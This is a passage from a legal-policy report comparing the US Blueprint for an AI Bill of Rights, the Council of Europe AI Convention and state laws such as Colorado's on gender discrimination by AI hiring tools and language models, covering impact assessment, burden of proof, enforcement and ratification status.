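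1. **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA).** The company describes what the system will do, how its developer built it and where the company will use it. It then identifies the rights at stake, including equal treatment of women and men.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** It finds out who may be affected and asks them about the risks. These people might include recent applicants, staff returning from parental leave and a trade union.
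3. **Risk and impact assessment.** For each possible harm, it considers how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and how probable it is. A lost interview is hard to reverse, because by the time the company discovers the mistake it may have filled the job.
4. **Mitigation plan.** It decides how to avoid or reduce each harm, and how to put things right for people whom the system harms anyway. It repeats the assessment when circumstances change.

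HUDERIA also includes questions about whether an organisation should use AI for the task at all, to be answered before it considers how. The Council of Europe's *Begründung zur Empfehlung CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026), the German version of the commentary on the equality recommendation, calls these "zero questions". The company might decide not to use AI if it receives only 30 applications a year.

HUDERIA helps an organisation plan an assessment, but does not set a limit for an acceptable gender gap. A company could hold every meeting and fill in every form without running a name-swap test. HUDERIA would therefore work best alongside the Blueprint's disparity tests.

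### What the 2026 recommendation adds to Article 10

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* (2026) on 4 March 2026. The recommendation is only guidance, so a government that ignores it has not broken Article 10 for that reason alone. Its commentary states that it is not an instrument for implementing the Convention and that its references to the Convention are not meant to affect the treaty's interpretation. But Article 10 contains almost no detail on methods, and the recommendation describes many that a government could use.

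It recommends some measures more firmly than others. States "should establish obligations" for developers and deployers to document their work and to explain a system's role in decisions to the people affected. Companies would also have to give the authorities and, where appropriate, those people information about the decision criteria and the training and test data. States should also introduce or maintain impact assessments that specifically consider gender equality, both before deployment and throughout the system's life. It asks states only to "strongly encourage" companies to carry out continuous testing and discrimination audits. States should consider certification schemes, and may assess whether to introduce strict liability, which would make a company responsible for discrimination even if it was not at fault.

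The Council of Europe also encourages states to review their rules on equality data, meaning statistics on characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. Testing for disparities requires such data, which privacy law can make hard to collect. The recommendation's definition of discrimination includes discrimination by proxy. The commentary gives shoe size as an example of a proxy for sex and notes that occupation can also be one.

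Companies may overlook the preamble's point that a system can comply with every law written specifically for AI and still discriminate. An employer whose software has passed all the checks under the EU's AI Act could therefore still lose a sex discrimination case.

The recommendation does not mention language models by name, but it covers models that generate text because it is technology-neutral and uses the Convention's definition of an AI system. Its guidance on generative systems is thin. Under it, states should require developers and deployers to make AI-generated content easier to identify and to tell people, as appropriate, when they are interacting with an AI system. States should also support projects that use AI to find hidden biases in data or to combat stereotypes and violence against women online. The commentary uses language models as an example of bias, citing a 2024 UNESCO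 study. When the researchers had three models complete sentences beginning "A gay person is", more than 60 per cent of the results were negative.

According to the commentary, states should consider low-risk systems as well as high-risk ones, because small effects can add up. The recommendation itself asks states to monitor AI's effects on equality in media, advertising, sport and culture. Both passages suit less obvious cases of gender bias, such as a story generator that makes every nurse a woman, better than a law designed for hiring software does.

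### Notice, explanation and complaints

If testing fails to prevent discrimination, the person affected needs a way to challenge it. The table compares what each document offers a woman whose job application was rejected by an employer using a language model. It assumes that the Convention is in force and that the government applies it to private employers.

| What she needs | Blueprint | Convention |
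|---|---|---|
| To know that software was involved | Notice that names who designed each component and who uses the system | Information communicated to her "where appropriate and applicable" (Article 14); notice if she interacts with the system herself (Article 15) |
| To know why she was rejected | An accurate explanation with the decision or soon afterwards | Enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed" (Article 14) |
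| A person to reconsider the decision | Timely human review, and an opt-out where appropriate | No express right, but "effective procedural guarantees" under existing law (Article 15) |
| Somewhere to complain | The organisation's own appeal process | An effective possibility of complaining to a competent authority (Article 14) |

The science office explained why notice is needed by describing an older, disabled client who lost home care. The client's lawyer could not find out why until a witness in court revealed that the state had adopted a new algorithm. A notice that names the maker of each component would be particularly useful with language models, because a rejected job applicant may otherwise know the employer but not the software firm or the company that trained the model.

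A valid explanation is much harder to provide. Under the Blueprint, it should accurately reflect the factors that led to the decision. An employer might ask the model why it rejected someone, but Karvonen and Marks found that such reasons can sound sensible while omitting the influence of gender. For decisions with serious consequences, the companion recommends using only "fully transparent models", whose whole behaviour the organisation can explain in advance. No large language model meets that standard, so the Blueprint, taken literally, advises against using one for the most serious decisions about people, including some in the public sector.

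According to the companion, when an appeal to a human reviewer succeeds, the organisation should enter the new decision throughout the system, undo the consequences of the old one and try to prevent the same error in future. The reviewer must also feel free to disagree with the software. In one of the Blueprint's examples, a hospital's program confused a woman's medication history with her dog's. She discovered the mistake, but the doctors were afraid to override the program, and she went without pain relief.

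Articles 14 and 15 of the Council of Europe Convention set more conditions. Parties must provide remedies only for human rights violations, and only to the extent that their other international obligations require. The duty to document applies to systems that could "significantly affect" human rights. The recommendation goes further than the Convention on human review, because it calls on states to ensure human oversight of systems with a significant impact on human rights. The Convention is stronger on complaints, because a public authority can investigate an employer that will not admit a mistake. The Blueprint creates no legal right to anything it recommends.

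Neither document helps much when a chatbot gives a woman biased salary advice. No one has made a decision about her that she could contest, and a notice that she is talking to a chatbot doesn't help because she already knows that.

### Why discrimination by software is hard to prove

When a program rejects a job applicant, she usually receives a short email, whereas with a recruiter she may hear a sexist remark or learn who got the job. She cannot see how the program would have scored the same CV with a man's name, or how it scored the other women who applied.

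With a public chatbot, she could at least ask her question again as a man. But chatbots pick words with some randomness, so two answers may differ by chance. Suppose the salaries a chatbot suggests for the same question typically vary by about $8,000 either way, and that it suggests $3,000 less to women on average. She would need about 112 answers as a woman and 112 as a man to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number for each gender is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8,000 ÷ 3,000)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance.

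Statistics about many applicants do not establish whether bias affected the result for any one of them. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, GPT-3.5 favoured men overall, but it gave both candidates the same answer in about 95 per cent of pairs. Most of the women it rejected would also have been rejected as men. A court might therefore accept that the tool was biased but doubt that a particular woman was denied an interview because of it.

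Someone with access to the software can repeat its decision, which isn't possible with a human interviewer. An investigator could resubmit the woman's application under a man's name, several times to allow for randomness, and compare the results. This requires the original application, the employer's instructions and the same version of the model. If the employer kept no records, or the developer has withdrawn that version, the investigator can't run the test. The documentation that Articles 14 and 16 call for therefore matters even if the applicant never reads it.

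A job applicant who resubmitted her application under a different name could still miss indirect discrimination, such as a penalty for career breaks. To show that, she would need every applicant's results, which probably only the employer or the software company has.

### Shifting the burden of proof

One response is to shift part of the burden of proof to the employer. EU law already does this in Article 19 of the directive on equal treatment at work, as Lütz notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Gender Equality and algorithmic discrimination* (2026). Once a woman establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

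The EU's Court of Justice has applied this idea to opaque decisions. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid individual supplements in a way its employees could not understand, and women earned less on average. The court held that the employer had to prove that its pay practice did not discriminate. A ranking that applicants cannot understand raises much the same problem, but a rejected applicant rarely has average figures comparing women with men, as the Danish employees did.

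*Meister* (2012) shows how hard that first step can be. Galina Meister, a software developer, applied twice for the same job. The company rejected her both times without an interview and refused to tell her whether it had hired someone else. The court decided that EU law gave her no right to that information, but that a national court could consider the refusal when deciding whether to presume discrimination. An employer that refuses to reveal anything about its screening software takes a similar risk.

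The Council of Europe's recommendation goes further by suggesting that states should apply their existing rules of evidence or consider new ones, including a shift in the burden of proof. This applies particularly where a claimant alleges that a company took no steps to prevent bias, and also where a company has broken a duty to disclose information. If the burden of proof shifted, an employer that had never tested its software would have little to offer in its defence. But a small firm that bought software without access to the model or the developer's tests might lose a case because of facts that only its supplier knew. That risk would give firms a good reason to demand test results before buying.

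In the United States, by contrast, the burden of proving intent in a disparate treatment case stays with the claimant. She can demand documents from the employer once she has sued, but many people will not start a lawsuit just to find out whether they have a case.

### Equality bodies and access to test results

Equality bodies are public institutions that help people who have suffered discrimination. They can see patterns across many complaints. A woman with one rejection email has little evidence, but an equality body that receives 300 complaints about the same hiring product has grounds to investigate.

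The Council of Europe recommends that states consider giving equality bodies the right to obtain information about AI systems and to test them. An equality body with this right could run thousands of paired CVs through an employer's actual tool, which no applicant could do. The Council also recommends that states, where appropriate, enable these bodies to bring court cases in their own name, so that a case doesn't have to depend on one woman's willingness to sue. The national oversight bodies that Article 26 of the Convention requires could have similar powers.

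EU law already provides some of this. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, they can ask the market regulator to organise a test of the system. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) explains to equality bodies how to use the Act in such investigations. The Council of Europe has also published guidelines for them, *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination*, by Shrishak and Pénicaud. These powers will help only if the bodies have the money and technical staff to use them, and the recommendation asks states to provide both.

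Getting access to companies' own test results would be cheaper than running new tests. The recommendation says companies should document their measures against bias so that affected people, equality bodies and, where relevant, civil society groups can obtain the records, particularly for legal proceedings. It also suggests public registers of systems with a significant impact on human rights. These registers could include summaries of impact assessments. A rejected applicant who found a gender gap in such a summary might have the facts she needs to shift the burden of proof.

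Disclosure could discourage testing. A company that records a gap of four percentage points has created evidence against itself, while a competitor that never tested has nothing to disclose. Shifting the burden of proof onto companies that took no preventive measures would reduce the competitor's advantage, because it would have to defend its software without test results.

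## The legal force of the Blueprint

The Blueprint has never been legally binding by itself. Executive orders made some of its ideas mandatory for federal agencies until January 2025. Colorado passed a law with a similar definition of algorithmic discrimination, but replaced it before it took effect. A woman in the United States who loses a job because of a biased language model relies mainly on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination.

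### Four senses of "binding"

People who call a document binding may mean that breaking it is unlawful, that it applies to them, that it is precise enough to follow, or that someone can enforce it. A document can be binding in one of these senses but not another.

| | Blueprint | Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | White paper with no legal force | Act of Congress |
| Whom it addresses | Anyone who designs, develops or deploys a system that could meaningfully affect people's rights or opportunities | Employers with at least 15 employees, employment agencies and trade unions |
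| Precision | Detailed advice on testing, but no standard for what is "unjustified" | Short, general prohibitions that courts have interpreted for 60 years |
| Enforcement | None | A federal agency, the Justice Department and people who suffer discrimination |

The Blueprint covers more organisations than Title VII and is more specific about software, but a company can ignore it without breaking the law. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's disclaimer, the Blueprint does not change any statute or "direct an interpretation" of one. A judge interpreting Title VII therefore need not use the Blueprint's definition of discrimination.

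The disclaimer also rules out any enforceable "right, benefit, or defense". Because the Blueprint provides no defense, an employer that ran every recommended disparity test could not defeat a discrimination claim just by citing it, although the test results might be useful evidence.

The Blueprint also does not limit any lawful activity of a government agency. An agency could use an untested language model to screen job applicants unless another rule prevented it. The science office noted that agencies remained subject to such rules, including an executive order on trustworthy AI that President Trump signed in December 2020.

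Non-binding advice can become binding if someone else adopts it. For example, a city could contractually require a software supplier to carry out the Blueprint's disparity tests. The Biden administration hoped the Blueprint would guide policy more broadly, wherever existing law didn't provide guidance.

### What became of the agency actions

On the day of the launch, the White House's *FACT SHEET* listed measures by federal agencies that would advance the Blueprint, some of them already under way. Their later histories vary considerably.

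| Measure listed in 2022 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Guidance on hiring algorithms and disability from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department | The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) work on possible rules against algorithmic discrimination and commercial surveillance | The FTC never issued the rules |
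| Statement by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if they use a complex algorithm | The duty comes from federal credit law, so it does not depend on the Bureau's statement |
| Proposed health department rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms | The department issued a final rule in 2024, and its duties on decision tools applied from May 2025 |
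| Planned non-discrimination standard for software that values homes | Six agencies issued a final rule in 2024, which took effect in October 2025 |
| Voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | NIST published it in January 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration called for the removal of its references to diversity, equity and inclusion |

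The two formal regulations lasted longer than the EEOC's guidance. An agency can quickly delete guidance from a website, but to repeal a regulation it generally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review.

Of these, the health rule applies most closely to the kind of care records in Rickman's study. It requires hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A hospital whose doctors relied on summaries like Gemma's would have reason to check the summaries.

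### The executive orders and the budget-office memos

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies but generally cannot create new duties for private companies unless a statute allows it. The next president can revoke it.

President Biden used two such orders to give parts of the Blueprint legal force. Executive Order 14091, of February 2023, adopted the Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination almost word for word. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required the Office of Management and Budget to set minimum practices for agencies' use of AI, which the order described as derived from the Blueprint and the NIST framework.

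The budget office did so in memo M-24-10, of March 2024. Unless they obtained an extension or waiver, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet the memo's requirements for any AI that affected people's rights, or stop using it. They had to assess the AI's effect on fairness and reduce any algorithmic discrimination they found. An agency that ranked applicants with a language model would have had to compare the results for women and men. A second memo, M-24-18, covered purchasing.

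President Trump revoked both orders on 20 January 2025, seven weeks after the deadline. Three days later he ordered the budget office to revise the memos, and in April the office replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22.

M-25-21 kept much of the earlier procedure. It applies to "high-impact" AI, which it defines partly by effects on civil rights and on access to education, housing, credit and employment, a list very close to the Blueprint's. Agencies had until April 2026 to introduce testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. But M-25-21 dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. An agency could now test whether its model ranked applicants accurately without comparing the results for women and men. Title VII would still apply to its hiring decisions, because a separate section of the Act covers federal employers.

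### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, came closer than any other state law to turning the Blueprint's principle on discrimination into duties for private companies. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people on a protected ground, while the Blueprint refers to "unjustified different treatment or impacts". Colorado's legislators replaced "unjustified", the Blueprint's vaguest word, with "unlawful", which tied the definition to existing discrimination law.

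Colorado's AI act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems every year. These requirements never took effect. The legislature postponed them from February to June 2026, and on 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the act was unconstitutional. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). KUNC's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that the department's lawyers argued the act endangered the country's position as "the global AI leader".

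Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case over the state's AI act, because the legislature might change the law. The court agreed on 27 April and shielded companies from penalties in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The legislature then passed a replacement in less than two weeks. The votes on third reading were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The governor signed the bill on 14 May.

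The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It neither defines algorithmic discrimination nor requires companies to prevent it. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and public benefits. If an employer in Colorado rejects a woman after a language model has ranked her CV, the employer must:

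- give notice that it uses such technology
- describe the decision and the technology's part in it within 30 days
- tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer
- let her correct wrong personal data
- offer a meaningful human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

The version number could help an investigator repeat the decision. Companies must also keep records for at least three years. But the rejected woman cannot sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

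She can still sue under Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law, and the new act may help her. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under that law, and requires courts to divide responsibility according to fault. If a court finds a software firm 70 per cent at fault for a discriminatory ranking, the firm cannot use a contract to pass its share to the employer. However, a developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to, which protects the maker of a general-purpose model if an employer uses the model for hiring without the maker's involvement.

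The act excludes chatbots that only provide information or advice, provided that nobody markets them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. The biased salary advice that Born and colleagues found would therefore usually fall outside the act. A tool that only summarises care notes for a social worker would probably fall outside it too, since the act excludes summaries that contain no score, recommendation or other inference. The Blueprint would cover the care summaries and, arguably, the salary advice.

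xAI's lawsuit could delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the litigation was continuing in October. The attorney general's office published draft rules that month and promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise does not bind future enforcement, and asked for at least a year to comply. Consumer groups, including EPIC, wanted stronger rules.

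### California and Illinois

California's new privacy rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement. They do not cover a decision if a recruiter understands the model's ranking, considers other information and has the power to overrule the model. Where the rules apply, a business must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person. A hiring tool can be exempt from that requirement if it works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate, so an employer that wants the exemption has a reason to test for gender bias.

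Other state rules deal with discrimination more directly. An Illinois law, in effect since 1 January 2026 according to AI Law Tracker's *Know Your AI Compliance Status*, forbids employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating on a protected ground. California's civil rights regulator has applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems since October 2025, and a company's bias tests, or the lack of them, can count as evidence. Both measures may be harder to challenge because they extend existing discrimination law to software rather than creating a separate system of duties, as Colorado's first act did.

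### Federal attempts to override state law

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He singled out Colorado's 2024 act and wrote that it might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups, as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

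The order also told the FTC to explain how federal consumer law might override state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in July, argues that consumers expect an AI system to give the most accurate answer it can. On this argument, a company that secretly steers the answers towards some other aim may be deceiving consumers, which federal law forbids. This applies even if the company is complying with a state law, because federal law prevails where the two conflict.

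Critics disputed several steps in the FTC's reasoning. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* denied that removing bias makes a system less accurate. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC lacks authority to override state laws. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a comment that eight other organisations also signed, asked the FTC to withdraw its statement.

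The FTC accepts in its proposed policy statement that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about what its model aims to do. If so, a company could correct its model to satisfy a state, tell its customers, and obey both state and federal law, which leaves little conflict for federal law to resolve. Colorado's law was the obvious example of such a conflict, but the act that replaced it requires notice and an offer of human review, which do not change what a model produces. In any case, a policy statement does not bind the courts, and this one was still a proposal when comments closed on 31 July 2026.

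Congress could override state laws much more securely than an executive order, which cannot do so by itself. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also displace state AI laws. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected both the Colorado and California rules to start on time.

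### Title VII and the retreat from disparate impact

Title VII applies to an employer's decisions whether a person or a program makes them. Maria could therefore allege disparate treatment if the program scored her lower than Daniel, or disparate impact if it penalised career breaks. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991.

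A disparate impact case has three stages. Suppose a language model selects 42 of 200 female applicants and 60 of 200 male applicants for interview. The rates are 21 and 30 per cent, so women succeed at 70 per cent of the men's rate. Under guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978, a figure below 80 per cent is a warning sign, though courts also ask whether the gap could be due to chance. The employer must then show business necessity. Even if it does, the women can win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less disparate impact. Another language model that chose equally good recruits with a smaller gender gap might be such an alternative.

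In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. He reasoned that employers who fear liability for any statistical gap will balance their workforce by race and sex, which is itself discrimination. The concern has some basis in the case law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' exam because too few Black candidates had done well. Supporters of disparate impact answer that it catches unintended barriers that serve no purpose. The hiring tool that penalised the word "women's" is an example.

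As a result of the order, the EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close almost all pending complaints that relied on disparate impact. Complainants could still go to court, but they lost the chance of a free government investigation, in which the EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues. A single applicant cannot do that.

But the president cannot repeal the 1991 provisions or stop a woman from suing under them. She must first file a complaint with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. Once the agency notifies her that she may sue, she has 90 days to do so, even if the agency never investigated. Congress could change the statute, the Supreme Court could narrow it or hold part of it unconstitutional, and another president could resume enforcement.

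### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important private case about hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that used its platform. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

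Workday argued that Title VII did not cover it because it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in July 2024, at an early stage of the case. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed it part of their traditional role, with its software recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claims to go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

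Gao and colleagues report that Workday has also had to face the claims of sex discrimination since a ruling in June 2026. The company denies that its software is biased.

The case shows that private claimants can still pursue disparate impact claims under Title VII that the EEOC would now probably drop. It also shows that the Act can apply to a company between the model's developer and the employer. The developer of a general-purpose model is in a stronger legal position than Workday, because employers have not delegated any of their hiring to it. A firm that builds a CV-ranking product on that model seems much closer to Workday's position.

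### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under its two principles, language models that federal agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Neutrality means that developers should not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

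The president's main example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. He argued that a government should not buy products that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology, and that the order would leave companies free to sell other customers whatever they liked. In memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, the budget office explained how agencies should write the principles into contracts. A supplier can comply largely by disclosing documents, such as its usage policy and a description of the model. A supplier that breaks the terms may lose the contract and have to pay for removing its product.

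Whether the order conflicts with correcting gender bias depends on the correction. Gemma's care summaries left out women's illnesses, so correcting the summaries would make the model more truthful. The order also condemns sex discrimination, which would include a hiring model's preference for women or for men. Correcting either problem should not cause a supplier trouble under the order.

The order is harder to apply to stories. It lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the practices it opposes. A developer that instructs its model to make half the nurses in its stories men is arguably doing that, although a fictional nurse is not a real person whose sex the model could misrepresent. The developer could reduce the risk of conflict with the order by publishing the instruction.

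Accuracy and equality can also conflict directly. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had required women to make larger pension contributions because women live longer on average. Although the average was correct, the Supreme Court held that the practice violated Title VII, which protects individuals and not just groups. Similarly, if a model accurately predicts that women will take more parental leave, an employer may not be able to use that prediction lawfully. The employer can avoid the problem by not requesting the prediction, so even here nobody has to make the model produce falsehoods.

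The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the order would push companies to abandon their work on biased outputs. The order's wording does not require that, but it lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts that developers should not build into models, and a cautious supplier may decide it is safest to do less about gender. Because developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, that choice would affect private customers too.

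### Did the Blueprint fail?

Few federal rules against algorithmic discrimination remain in place, so by that measure the Blueprint achieved little. The orders that adopted the Blueprint's definition lasted less than two years, and Colorado's first act never protected any applicants. The federal rules on health and home valuation remain, but neither covers hiring or ordinary chatbots.

The Blueprint still had influence. Its influence on agencies is documented, because Executive Order 14110 named it as a source. The evidence for Colorado is weaker. The two definitions are very similar, but legislators in several states had been working together on AI bills and may have taken the wording from one another.

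Later rules have kept more of the Blueprint's ideas about procedure than its ideas about discrimination. The Trump administration kept the requirements for testing, human oversight and appeals for high-impact federal systems but dropped the duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination. Colorado also dropped that duty, while keeping notice, explanation and human review. A rejected job applicant in Colorado may therefore soon have a right to learn that a language model ranked her, but no rule specific to AI requires the employer to check whether the model ranks women fairly.

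The procedures cannot all be credited to the Blueprint either. EU data protection law has given people a right to human review of some automated decisions since 2018, and New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring tools in 2021, the year before the Blueprint appeared.

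## The legal force of the Convention

The Convention is not yet in force. It needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Once in force, it will require governments to have measures against discrimination by AI systems, but existing laws can count, and it has no court of its own. In the EU, its effect on companies will depend largely on the AI Act, whose rules for hiring software now start in December 2027.

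### Four ratifications short

On 23 October 2026, the Treaty Database still listed only the EU's ratification of the Council of Europe treaty, and no news of another had appeared by early December. For the treaty to be in force by then, it would have needed its fifth ratification by the end of August. Some trade publications wrongly describe it as already in force. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) may add to the confusion by referring to a "legally binding treaty" with the EU as its first Party.

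The EU's ratification counts towards the five that Article 30(3) requires, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. Moldova, Canada and Israel reported in April 2026 that they were trying to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). Switzerland's route to ratification was a topic at a conference in Zurich in September. If all four countries ratified, the total would reach five, but the treaty would still not enter into force because only Moldova and Switzerland are member states.

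The EU's decision to join on behalf of its members makes the threshold harder to reach. None of the 27 EU states is to ratify separately, so the three ratifications must come from the other 19 members of the Council of Europe. Fifteen of those have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine.

Because of the three-month waiting period, a fifth ratification on 10 January 2027 would bring the treaty into force on 1 May 2027, provided that three of the five came from member states. Even if all the missing ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the treaty could not enter into force before 1 April 2027. A committee of government representatives acts as the treaty's custodian until the Parties can hold their first meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)* page.

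### What a signature obliges a state to do

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts that much of it reflects customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

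The duty is weak in practice. It forbids only acts that would make the treaty pointless, not everything the treaty would forbid once in force. A signatory need not test its hiring software, set up an oversight body or answer a rejected applicant's complaint. The EU has a similar interim duty because it has ratified the treaty, which is not yet in force.

The United States signed the Convention under President Biden on 5 September 2024. The State Department said then that the country had "long" supported the treaty's principles, including non-discrimination. President Trump has since told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases. That instruction probably does not breach the interim duty, because the treaty leaves the meaning of discrimination largely to existing law and because a later president could resume enforcement.

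The Treaty Database shows no US ratification and no notice that the United States has renounced its signature. The United States has renounced a signature before. In 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, whose statute the Clinton administration had signed.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, in its list of them, but not the AI treaty. The review behind the order covered treaties to which the United States was already a party. The country had only signed the AI treaty, so the treaty's absence from the list does not amount to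 approval. The president said he was still reviewing further findings.

The signature therefore remains in place, but it does not protect women in the United States from biased language models. Ratification would normally require the consent of two thirds of the Senate, although presidents conclude many international agreements without that consent. Nothing the administration has done on AI and discrimination suggests that it will try to ratify the Convention.

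### How strong the duties are

Once the Council of Europe treaty is in force, how strictly each article binds a Party will depend on the article's wording. The treaty phrases below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Wording | Where it appears | What it asks of a government |
|---|---|---|
| "shall ensure" | Procedural safeguards for people whose rights a system significantly affects (Article 15(1)); independence of oversight bodies (Article 26) | Achieve the result |
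| "measures to ensure" | Respect for human rights obligations (Article 4); accountability for harm (Article 9) | Have measures that can achieve the result |
| "measures with a view to ensuring" | Equality and non-discrimination (Article 10(1)) | Have measures that aim at the result |
| "seek to ensure" | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 15(2)) | Make a real effort |
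| "take, as appropriate, measures to promote" | Reliability of AI systems (Article 12) | Decide what is appropriate and do it |
| "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | Controlled environments for testing new systems (Article 13) | Consider it |

The treaty does not define these phrases, so the order is a matter of interpretation, and the difference between "with a view to ensuring" and "seek to ensure" is slight. But Article 10(1) clearly belongs somewhere in the middle. A government with no measures against discrimination by AI would breach it, but one biased model would not prove a breach.

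Article 4 applies to sex discrimination as well as Article 10, because the right not to suffer it is part of human rights law. Article 4 calls for measures "to ensure" respect for human rights obligations. A lawyer arguing that a government had done too little about a biased benefits system would probably rely on both articles. Article 10 would be more useful for stereotypes and other inequalities that may not violate anyone's rights.

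Article 17 also sets a firm obligation, but it concerns how governments carry out the treaty. For example, a state that set up a complaints service for people harmed by AI would have to open it to women and men on equal terms. The article does not separately require the AI systems themselves to treat women and men equally.

### When existing law is enough

Most of the duties, including those in Articles 10 and 16, allow a Party to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the Council of Europe commentary on Article 1, new measures and existing ones "may be equally sufficient". Even measures with no legal force can count, such as an agreement with industry that helps companies regulate themselves.

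According to the same commentary, each Party should assess the risks in a given context, including imbalances of power that could widen existing inequalities, before deciding whether its existing laws and other measures deal with them. Article 1(2) requires measures to match the severity and probability of the harm. Software that decides who gets home care therefore needs stricter measures than a chatbot that recommends films, for which a light approach may be enough.

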